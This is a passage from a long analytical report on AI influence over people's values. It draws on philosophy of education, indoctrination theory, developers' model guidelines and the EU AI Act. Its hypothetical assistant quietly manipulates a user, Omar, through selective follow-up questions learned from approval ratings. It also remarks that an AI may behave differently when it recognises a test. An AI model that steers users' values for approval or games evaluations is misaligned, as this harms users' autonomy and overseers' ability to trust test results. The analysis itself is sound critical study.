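Ammann and Nguyen mostly ask what happens to one person or group at a time. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar argue that this focus misses much of the problem. They discuss AI systems, such as those used for online advertising and recommendations, that analyse people's data and target them with content intended to shape their behaviour. They distinguish objections about what such a system does to an individual from what they call structural objections, which concern who gains power, knowledge and resources,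 and effects that are tiny for each person but large in total.

Benn and Lazar judge that targeted advertising isn't especially effective on individuals, so the claim that it controls people is weak. They worry mainly that a few companies have gained power over whole populations, and that societies have no accepted way to authorise or limit it. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* also rejects the argument that people have little control over such influence, and instead explains the harm through Nguyen's theory of value collapse.

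Scale matters partly because different influences can cancel out. Suppose a thousand advisers each advise a different thousand nurses, and each adviser shifts the share who put their careers first by two percentage points, up or down at random. Each adviser changes the outcome for 20 nurses, but the shifts mostly cancel, so the typical net change among the million nurses is about 20 × √1000, or roughly 630. If a single assistant with the same two-point bias advises all of them, the net change is 20,000, even though no individual nurse is under more pressure.

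Having several AI companies might not solve this, because their systems could share a bias. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to any of three AI systems shifted people's stated priorities towards a more personal focus, though nobody had told the systems to persuade anyone. The shift had faded by the next task, so it may have had no lasting effect. But people who make a decision during or just after a conversation would do so while the shift was strongest.

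Ammann expects companies to steer people towards simpler and more predictable values, because predictable customers are more profitable. A critic replied that this isn't inevitable. A system might gain more from people whose tastes keep changing but who are easy to please, and clickbait can make people less predictable. If the critic is right, scale makes any shared bias matter more but doesn't determine its direction.

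Ammann's criterion also has a gap when a platform influences many people at once. Finley and every other user can stop watching jazz videos, but none of them can redirect what the platform promotes to everyone else. People may therefore be able to steer their own values without anyone outside the company being able to steer the overall change. Benn and Lazar add that technology companies encourage people to see themselves as individuals making private choices, which makes it harder for them to act together.

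### Norms for an assistant's role

Tan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected, instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. It wouldn't assume that it knows what someone values, and if two options seemed impossible to compare, it would help the person make an informed choice without judging which was better.

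This suits the nurse well. Like Greenspan's appeal to the terms of a relationship, it would stop her assistant from taking sides, and nobody would have to know what she truly valued.

However, the role doesn't specify which changes in her values are acceptable. Tan and colleagues write that a good assistant lets values grow through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. They cite Ammann here, so their ideal relies on an account like Ammann's and can't replace it.

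People are supposed to settle such details by negotiating. Tan and colleagues discuss several views of what makes an agreement fair. An agreement might be fair if everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position, or the norms might have to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. If people can't negotiate, an AI could follow the norms they would have agreed on. If they disagree, they could each use their own system, as long as it hardly affects anyone else.

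Each of these options has a problem when the norms are about influence on values:

- **Actual agreement** depends on what people want, which AI may already have shaped. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years may see nothing wrong with an assistant that takes sides.
- **Hypothetical agreement** may have no single answer. As in the survey about communist reporters, the result might depend on which question the imagined negotiators took up first.
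- **Separate systems** can still affect other people, because values spread between friends, colleagues and family.

To some extent, the proposal replaces the question of how the nurse's values may form with the question of how an agreement may form, but the second question may be easier. The nurse can be unsure whether her career or her mother comes first and still be certain that she doesn't want her adviser to favour whichever answer gets higher ratings. People who disagree about careers and families could also accept a rule against this, especially if they don't know which way a biased assistant would push them. Tan and colleagues likewise expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every outcome.

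Ammann's criterion could apply to the agreement itself. The test would be whether the people who live under it can slow, stop or redirect it. They would need regular chances to revise the norms and a way to hear objections without going through the assistants. If most people asked their assistants how assistants ought to behave, a large majority for the existing rules would be weak evidence that they were fair.

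## What does the line between moral education and indoctrination teach?

Parents teach a two-year-old to share, tell the truth and say sorry long before she could consent to these lessons or to the norms by which adults shape her values. She has no settled values for them to respect or override. Nor can they use what she would have valued without any upbringing as a baseline, since a child nobody brought up wouldn't even learn to speak. Yet few people think parents and teachers may shape children however they like. People distinguish education from indoctrination, which makes education the closest human precedent for an AI that influences values still being formed.

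The distinction between education and indoctrination is fairly recent. According to *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (Lang, 2007), Americans used the two words as synonyms into the early twentieth century. "Indoctrination" became an accusation when John Dewey and other progressive educators attacked authoritarian schooling. Lang argues that its modern meaning serves the liberal ideal of a person who thinks rationally for herself. If so, anyone who objects to indoctrination already has a view about what kind of person education should produce. But that view leaves many questions open, since someone can want the nurse to think for herself without having an opinion about whether she should take the job.

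### Habit before reason

The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters saw a puzzle in how children learn to think for themselves. He wrote that they "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition" (quoted in Harðarson, 2021, *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*). Children need habits such as listening and telling the truth before they can follow an argument about whether those habits are good. But someone can act from habit without having a reason, and a very well-trained child might never ask for one. This is a difficulty for anyone who agrees with Aristotle that good character begins in habit, because Aristotle didn't explain in detail how habit leads to autonomy. As Harðarson notes, though, the puzzle isn't a logical contradiction.

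Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, replies that habit and reflection can be compatible, and that forming habits is part of how good people learn to see the world correctly. For example, a child who is used to comforting her friends may notice sooner when one of them is upset, which gives her more to reason about. This is plausible for some habits, but a habit of never contradicting adults would probably have the opposite effect.

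*The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out that teaching develops children's ability to judge for themselves. Teachers therefore can't avoid the problem by holding back until children have that ability. Even a teacher who leaves the classroom walls bare to avoid influencing pupils still shapes them by that choice. The nurse's assistant is in a similar position when it decides to stay silent.

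In *Does indoctrination still matter?*, Hand (2025) rejects some theorists' conclusion that indoctrination is unavoidable, along with claims that it is impossible or desirable. One way to reject the conclusion that it is unavoidable is to set a condition on early training. Lang reports that the philosopher Thomas Green allowed teaching without reasons, such as warning a small child about hot stoves, but only so that reasons could later "redeem" the beliefs.

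### Four tests of indoctrination

Philosophers have tried to identify indoctrination by what a teacher teaches, how, with what intention and with what result.

Antony Flew defended a content test, which defines indoctrination as implanting doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, discusses a similar test based on ideology and objects that it would count ordinary civic education as indoctrination, since teaching children why democracy is just also promotes an ideology. Limiting the test to bad ideologies is difficult because people disagree about which ones are bad. R. M. Hare objected that a content test assumes there is a right doctrine and that the teacher knows it. The test can also miss cases where the belief isn't a doctrine in Flew's sense. Raimondi (2021), in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, describes John White's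 example of a teacher who tries to indoctrinate a pupil into believing that Melbourne is the capital of Australia. White was also worried about teachers who convince pupils that they aren't very intelligent.

John Wilson favoured identifying indoctrination by its method. On his view, an indoctrinated pupil holds a belief because of something like a wish to obey authority, rather than because of the reasons for it. But children learn their multiplication tables by drill, and hardly anyone calls that indoctrination. A teacher can also give reasons and still indoctrinate. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whom Ranalli quotes, observe that flagrant indoctrinators often teach arguments for their doctrine and rebuttals of its critics.

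The best-known test of intention comes from Ivan Snook, who held that teachers indoctrinate if they intend pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. According to Raimondi, Snook counts a result as intended if the teacher wants it or foresees it as likely, but not if the teacher merely could have foreseen it. Brian Crittenden objected that a sincere teacher who is wrong about the evidence still indoctrinates. That seems too harsh on honest mistakes. A stronger counterexample is a teacher who grew up in a cult and might sincerely believe that she encourages questions, while her pupils leave unable to imagine that the cult is wrong. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, also denies that intention is necessary, and complains that the whole debate neglects the learner's experience.

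Callan and Arena focus on indoctrination's effect on the learner, which they say is closed-minded belief. Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, quotes their definition of closed-minded people as those who can't or won't give due regard to reasons against a belief because they are too emotionally attached to its truth. Contrary evidence threatens their identity because the belief has become part of it. Closed-mindedness comes in degrees, and people can recover from it.

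Siegel's counterexample is a teacher who makes students so credulous and lazy that they can't think critically about what they have learned. They aren't closed-minded, but Siegel is inclined to say the teacher has indoctrinated them. He thinks the real fault is that they don't base their beliefs on evidence, though he admits his intuitions conflict. Ranalli raises the opposite problem. Pupils who dismiss the flat-earth theory without considering it may be dogmatic, but it isn't obvious that their teacher did anything wrong.

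Ranalli's longer account, *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), traces closed-mindedness to teaching pupils that it is wrong to consider alternatives seriously. Liberal democratic beliefs can be taught this way too. On this account, the flat-earth case counts as indoctrination if the teacher taught pupils that it was shameful to wonder about the theory, but not if the teacher merely left it out.

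Raimondi concludes from these disputes that indoctrination is a kind of manipulation rather than bad education. It gives people a self-reinforcing defect in how they respond to reasons, and this defect serves the manipulator. The same defect can arise in an echo chamber without anyone wanting it. Raimondi also argues that trying to cure it with ordinary education can make people's views more extreme. If that is right, showing someone the other side after months of one-sided conversation may come too late.

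Most of the debate about indoctrination is about beliefs. Wilson distinguishes persuading a boy that God will punish him for masturbating, which may be indoctrination, from simply making him feel fear and disgust about it, which is conditioning. Under this distinction, a chatbot that made the nurse's evenings delightful whenever she talked about work would not be indoctrinating her, but it might change her values more than any argument could.

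### The adult the child will become

Another approach judges an upbringing by what it leaves the child able to do as an adult. As Raimondi reports, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so parents shouldn't make decisions that undermine their children's later autonomy. This standard doesn't depend on what the child already values. Claudia Mills objected that an open future is neither possible nor desirable, and that parents can't reasonably be expected to encourage ways of life that violate their own moral principles.

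Mills is right that no upbringing keeps everything open. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day won't also become a gymnast, and one who tries every hobby for a month probably won't master any. A more modest version of Feinberg's right would protect a child's ability to examine and leave a way of life, without requiring parents to keep every option available. The idea needs the same change before it can apply to the nurse. Her assistant can't keep both the job and her present life open forever, but it can avoid making her less able to reconsider.

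Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers use a similar idea to explain how a child's first values could be authentic when there is no earlier self to approve them. They argue that instilled values can be authentic relative to the morally responsible adult whom education is supposed to produce, provided that neither the values nor the way of instilling them prevents her from being responsible for what she later does. An ordinary habit of honesty would meet this condition, but a terror of ever questioning her father might not.

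A religious upbringing and a secular one could both pass a process-based criterion and produce adults with opposite values. That is acceptable, because the criterion applies to how values are taught, not to which values result. It is harder to tell which lasting effects an upbringing could have avoided, because every upbringing has some.

### What may a teacher present as settled?

Michael Hand has tried to say which moral standards teachers may ask children to accept. In Hand (2019), in *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, he starts with three claims that seem hard to combine:

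1. Moral education aims to get children to adopt moral standards and believe that those standards are justified.
2. Reasonable people disagree about what morality requires and why.
3. Teaching a standard as justified when reasonable people disagree about it is indoctrination.

Hand responds that the disagreement has limits. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, have limited sympathy for strangers, and compete for scarce resources. Groups of such people tend to fall into conflict unless most members hold themselves and each other to some basic standards, such as keeping promises, helping those in need, and not killing, stealing or lying. Hand thinks this argument is decisive, so teachers can use it to persuade children without indoctrinating them. In his view, teachers should discourage unjustified standards and take no side on controversial ones, such as a ban on eating meat.

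Hand's theory also covers feelings and habits. *Defining morality, applying standards and shaping attitudes* (Hand, 2020) says that adults should bring children to adopt only standards that have a sound justification, and should explain that justification as soon as the children can understand it. This is close to Green's condition, but it also limits what adults may train children to feel.

Like Callan and Arena, Hand (2018) judges teaching by its result. In *Moral education and indoctrination*, he argues that teaching indoctrinates if it leaves people with beliefs they don't hold for good reasons, whatever the teacher intended. Such beliefs are hard to correct because they were never based on evidence.

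Critics doubt that his central argument is decisive. Clayton and Stevens, in *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, name eleven prominent philosophers who reject the contract-based approach to morality that his argument resembles. *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* warns that a teacher who relies on his argument could indoctrinate by accident. Hand answers that he is offering one good argument for a few standards, not a theory of all morality, and that other arguments may support those standards too. This is a fair answer, though a teacher who told children that his argument gave the only possible reason not to steal would be misleading them.

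### If no moral standard is true independently of us

Hand's test may seem to require moral truths. If no moral standard is true independently of what people want and think, teachers have no moral knowledge to pass on. Tillson (2017), in *The problem of rational moral enlistment*, remarks that without such knowledge "the problem of indoctrination loses its sting". It would be odd to doubt all moral standards and still worry about indoctrinating children.

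However, Hand's argument starts from things that nearly everyone wants, such as safety and cooperation, and shows that common standards help to secure them. It doesn't depend on independent moral truths, and Hand takes no position on what ultimately makes something a reason for action. An atheist can accept the argument, and so can a believer who adds that God forbids stealing.

Clayton and Stevens see a problem with basing morality on cooperation. If moral standards exist to keep the peace, and indoctrination would keep it more reliably than argument, it isn't clear why teachers shouldn't indoctrinate. Thomas Hobbes gave the sovereign power to decide which doctrines were good for peace. Hand replies that indoctrination harms children by damaging their ability to think for themselves, and that his argument supports a moral standard against harming people. Tillson adds the more practical point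 that people who were never given reasons for their beliefs can't update them as new information comes in. A society that had indoctrinated everyone would find it hard to correct its mistakes.

Prendergast (2025), in *On Justification in Moral Education*, argues that teachers can teach morality without justifying its foundations, just as they can teach arithmetic without explaining what numbers ultimately are. In an example from White, three-year-old Jason pushes his little sister over, and his mother tells him that he has hurt her and should give her a cuddle. His sister's pain is a good reason not to push her, and people with very different theories of morality can accept it. Prendergast would let teachers offer several such reasons.

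Shared reasons are probably enough for basic standards. Jason's mother has given him a reason that he can understand now and examine later, and she hasn't had to settle any question about moral truth. But shared reasons may not be enough for the rest of morality. Prendergast reports Tillson's objection that a peaceful and stable society might still keep slaves or despise outsiders. Tillson proposes beginning with the moral judgements that students hold most firmly, then adjusting those judgements and the students' general principles until they fit together. This could justify more than an interest in peace alone does, although a student's conclusions might depend on which judgements came first.

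People may also share a reason only because the same influence has shaped them all. If one company's assistants had taught most of a country to care about status above everything else, an appeal to status would seem reasonable to nearly everyone. Hand's starting point is fairly safe from this problem, though narrower values are less so. He quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that the general wish to live is built into concepts such as danger, harm and cure.

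Shared reasons also settle only part of the nurse's problem. They rule out leaving her mother without care, but don't settle whether she should put her career first, so under Hand's rule an adviser shouldn't encourage her either way. Designers would still have to make sure the assistant's questions didn't favour one side.

### Applying the tests to AI

These theories were made for human teachers, and some of them don't suit AI well. A test of content hardly applies to an assistant that mostly asks questions. Where it does apply, Hare's objection becomes more serious, because a company that trained its assistant to teach the right doctrine would be deciding what is right on behalf of everyone who used it. A chatbot can easily pass a test of method, because it can produce reasons for almost anything. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those reasons can be persuasive without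 being accurate.

Snook's test has an awkward consequence for developers. Suppose a company finds that opening with the question about careers makes nurses more ambitious, and releases the assistant anyway. Because the company foresees this effect, it can count as intended. A rival that never checked could have foreseen the effect but didn't. If intention were the whole test, the rival would be judged more leniently because it hadn't checked.

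The outcome test transfers best to AI influence, but it has to cover the credulous students Siegel worried about as well as the closed-minded ones. Sharma and colleagues found people who systematically left moral judgement to a chatbot. A test for closed-mindedness alone could miss them, because they might drop a belief as soon as the chatbot suggested it.

Designers could test for both problems by following up with nurses who had come to put their careers first. Some nurses would get news relevant to that choice, such as that a parent's health had worsened, and others would get irrelevant news, either from the assistant or from another source. A nurse who can still think for herself should reconsider only if the news is relevant, whoever tells her. A closed-minded nurse would ignore both kinds of news, and a credulous one might follow whatever the assistant implied. Someone would still have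 to judge which news was relevant.

Chatbots that teach by Socratic questioning seem the least likely to indoctrinate. They suit the controversies on which Hand wants teachers to take no side. But a tutor that treated every question as open would also mislead children. Ranalli gives the example of a class that seriously debates Holocaust denial, which makes denial look like an informed position. A tutor that asked Jason to list the arguments for and against pushing his sister would make a similar mistake.

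Questions can be one-sided too. A Socratic chatbot could lead the nurse towards taking the job without asserting anything, by asking only what she would regret about staying. A good human questioner would also challenge the answer she was moving towards. Designers could check whether the chatbot does the same.

### Where the comparison fails

The standard for an AI advising adults is stricter than the standard for parents teaching young children. Parents may train a toddler without giving reasons because she can't follow them yet. The nurse may not have ranked her career and her mother, but she can follow any argument her assistant could give. If Hand's rule is to explain things as soon as the learner can understand them, the assistant has no excuse for waiting. Adults' firm convictions and long experience also make them harder to indoctrinate, but children, who have neither, use chatbots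 too.

Teachers usually answer to parents, head teachers and the local community, who can see how a child is turning out. An AI company answers mainly to its customers and investors, and must follow whatever rules a government imposes. But local control can let a majority teach its religion to other families' children. Lang quotes a 1953 description of early American public schools in mostly Protestant areas, which avoided the doctrines that divided Protestants but still taught the ones they all accepted. A Catholic family there might have preferred to have their children taught by a distant company with no interest in their religion.

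Pupils also have many teachers, who disagree with one another. *Indoctrination and social context* (2017) criticises theories that look only at one teacher and one learner, and proposes judging the whole system of people in authority who make someone closed-minded or keep them that way. On that view, a dogmatic history teacher may do little lasting damage in a school where the English teacher encourages argument. If the same AI model taught both subjects and helped with the homework, it could repeat the same bias in every lesson. One model can also teach millions of children, so a pupil's friends might have no other view to offer.

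AI has some advantages over human teachers. It has no pride to protect when a pupil proves it wrong, and it doesn't get tired of a child who keeps asking "why?", although such patience is also useful for indoctrination. AI is also easier to examine. A school inspector sees a few lessons, and the teacher knows the inspector is there. Researchers can ask an AI tutor the same question ten thousand times, changing only the pupil's religion or sex, and compare the answers. This helps only if the company lets outsiders run these tests and repeats them when it changes the model. An AI may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as teachers do.

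School also ends. Lang quotes Dewey's view that the purpose of education is to enable people to continue their own education, so a good teacher becomes less necessary over time. A company that earns money from continued use has no incentive to make its product less necessary. If the nurse's AI assistant is to resemble a good teacher, she should find the next hard decision easier to think through without it. Researchers could test that by giving her a hard decision to make without the assistant.

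## What do AI developers and lawmakers now forbid or require?

Some AI developers say they want their models to help people think for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should treat users. Google DeepMind has a policy on models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and the European Union bans some manipulative AI. These rules rely on different standards, including the method of influence, whether it could be disclosed, what the user asked for and how much harm follows.

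Applying all of these rules to one case shows how they differ. Omar, an accountant, talks to an AI assistant most evenings. It asks interested questions about his projects but doesn't follow up when he mentions his friends. When he can't choose between a friend's birthday dinner and finishing a report, it lists what he would gain by finishing the report. It never says anything false. After eight months he cares less about his friends and more about his work, and he is content with that. Nobody at the company planned this. Users gave higher ratings to conversations about work, and training on those ratings led the assistant to favor the topic.

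### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training Claude on a simple list of rules, so much of the text explains how to exercise judgement.

Its main test for influence is the method used. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

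The test of means mostly doesn't rule out what Omar's assistant does, because asking a man about his job isn't a trick. Anthropic does count selective emphasis as deception when it creates a false impression. Omar may wrongly assume that his assistant gives equal attention to every part of his life, but his beliefs about his friends and work are true.

Disclosure is a stricter test. The assistant would have to be comfortable telling Omar, "I encourage you when you talk about work, and you have stopped seeing your friends." That would be awkward to admit, which suggests that something is wrong even if Omar never notices the pattern. But the assistant applies this test to itself, and if training produced the habit, the assistant may be unaware of it and so unable to disclose it. An assistant that sincerely thought careers matter more than friends might also be comfortable saying so, like the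 sincere recruiter who falls outside Noggle's definition of manipulation.

In the constitution, Anthropic also says it wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking, because Claude talks to so many people. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, and Omar, as he is now, might well endorse his reliance.

The passage that most clearly applies to this case is about being a good presence in someone's life. It lists fostering isolation as something people recognise as corrosive, and encouraging genuine connection as a sign of real care. This standard depends partly on outcomes, so it counts against an assistant that draws Omar away from his friends, but probably not against one that uses the same methods to draw him away from his work and towards his friends. Most people would accept that difference, but it relies on a view about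 what makes a life go well.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now rests on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

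*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the most relevant passage, in which OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that takes instructions literally or "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in cases they hadn't anticipated. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI asks its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. The model can raise these things, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

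This approach suits constructed values well. Ideal reflection may not lead to a single verdict, but the model uses its guess about that reflection only to decide what to mention, and the user does the reflecting. Omar's assistant could point out that he has turned down four invitations this month and ask whether he is happy with that, without any theory of what he truly values. How it asked would still influence him. His actual assistant falls short because it learned in training to pursue approval and never raised what he was overlooking.

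Consent matters more under OpenAI's rules than under Anthropic's. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. Omar could ask for an assistant that keeps him focused on his career, but he would have to ask explicitly. According to Newsroom America, the model shouldn't take a particular perspective merely because the user seems to want to hear it, so it shouldn't promote ambition on the guess that an accountant would like hearing about it.

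Instructions from a developer are harder to judge. Suppose a company builds a productivity app on an OpenAI model and tells the model to favour work whenever work and leisure conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included red-line principles for all uses of its models, and one of them forbids using the models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz finds the red lines unchanged in the new version. The red lines would presumably rule out an app that hid its purpose. If the app advertises itself as a way to get more done, someone still has to decide whether steering Omar away from his friends is manipulation or the service he signed up for.

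Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. OpenAI mentions that someone might regret sending an angry email, but that case is easy because most people would see the mistake by morning. No single evening with Omar contains such a mistake, and he may never regret any of those evenings.

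### Google DeepMind's threshold for severe harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specifies what the company will do when a model reaches one. One threshold covers harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

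Before releasing such a model to the public, Google DeepMind would write a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body would have to agree. The company calls this threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

Omar's assistant falls far below this threshold, because his friendships aren't a high-stakes context in the intended sense and one man's loss isn't severe harm. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a hostile actor exploits a model's abilities. That doesn't describe a company's own product gradually changing its users, even if it has millions of them. Google has other policies for less severe risks, so it wouldn't necessarily permit behaviour that this framework doesn't cover.

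Two details of the framework matter for gradual influence. It has lower "tracked" levels for weapons risks and for AI research and misalignment, meant to catch significant but not severe harm, but it has none for manipulation. Also, when the company assesses a model that has reached the threshold, it may consider whether other firms' public models can do the same with weaker safeguards, since the new model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company's assistant nudged users towards work in the same way, each company could truthfully conclude that its own made little difference.

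An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its first ban, on manipulative techniques, has several elements, and all of them must be present:

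1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
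5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. But the system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique or impair people's ability to make informed decisions.

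The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They aren't binding, and the EU's courts make the final decision on what the bans mean. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to, for example because those techniques earn good feedback from users. This happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users. So the company can't defend Omar's assistant merely by showing that nobody meant to change him.

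The fourth element's baseline is what the person would have decided without the technique. This is easier to apply than a baseline of values, because it depends on what Omar would have done, not on what he truly cares about. Without the technique, he would probably have gone to more birthday dinners.

The case probably fails on the third element. Omar knows whose birthday it is and what the report is worth to his career. The assistant made him care more about work, but given that priority, he made an informed and competent decision when he chose the report. A lawyer could argue that the assistant impaired his judgement by hiding one side from him for eight months, but Omar could have thought of his friends at any time.

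Harm would also be difficult to prove. Under the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so a slow pace alone is no defence. If Omar became severely depressed, that might satisfy the fifth element. While he is content, his loss counts as significant harm only if friendship is good for him whether or not he still wants it. The second ban doesn't protect him either, unless he belongs to a vulnerable group. If he were fourteen and the assistant exploited his inexperience, that ban would be much more likely to apply, though someone would still have to show significant harm.

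*Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), by Matija Franklin and co-authors, argued that an early draft of the Act overlooked changes in preferences. The draft's first ban covered only subliminal techniques. The final version adds manipulative and deceptive techniques and covers effects as well as aims, but it still concerns behaviour and decisions. The criticism still applies, because an influence that first changes someone's preferences can leave every later decision looking free and informed.

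A defender of the Act could reply that a ban on changing preferences would threaten teaching software, meditation apps and much advertising, and that courts would have to decide which preferences people ought to have kept. That is a fair objection to a general ban, but a narrower rule might cover systems that make it harder for people to notice or reverse a change in their preferences. Regulators could check for that without deciding whether people should prefer friends or work.

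The Act's other requirements add little in this case. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, and Omar already knows this. A voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but, much like Google DeepMind's threshold, it focuses on large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions.

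| Rule | Main standard | Does it catch Omar's assistant? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Means and disclosure, with some judgement of outcomes | Yes, mainly because the assistant isolates him | If it drew him towards his friends instead |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Support for the user's own choices, and consent | Probably, because it pursued approval and left out what he was overlooking | If Omar had explicitly asked for it |
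| Google DeepMind's framework | Severe harm through misuse | No | If someone misused a very capable model in a high-stakes context |
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Means, effect on decisions, and harm | Probably not | If it impaired his judgement and he came to serious harm |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Vulnerability and harm | No | If he were a child, for instance, and came to serious harm |

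The two rules most likely to catch the case are ones that companies wrote for themselves and can rewrite.

### Do models keep to the rules?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. It has tested earlier models against earlier versions, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of prompts for checking how well models follow each principle. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a separate benchmark for emotional reliance, which bears on Omar's friendships. The company reports that an update that month cut the share of undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, but this figure doesn't measure how the responses affect the people who read them.

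Outside researchers have found gaps between developers' rules and their models' behavior. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' guidelines, using the developers' models as judges. Compliance differed by up to 20%. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) tested whether assistants support human agency. Its six measures included avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst on that measure. Both studies came before the 2026 documents, so they don't show how well current models follow the current rules.

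In a study from March, Google DeepMind (2026) tested effects on people directly. It measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which an AI steered them, explicitly or not. Afterwards it measured their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. The study separates how often a model tries to manipulate people from how well it succeeds. This matters for enforcement because a ban on certain techniques addresses the attempts, while a ban on harmful effects addresses their success.

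Omar's assistant could do well on a benchmark that scores one reply at a time, because each of its replies is polite, relevant and true. The pattern would show up only across many conversations. A company could look for it by comparing how often its assistant follows up on remarks about friends with how often it follows up on remarks about work. Armstrong's test of changing an AI's goals could then show whether the assistant's questions follow users' ratings.
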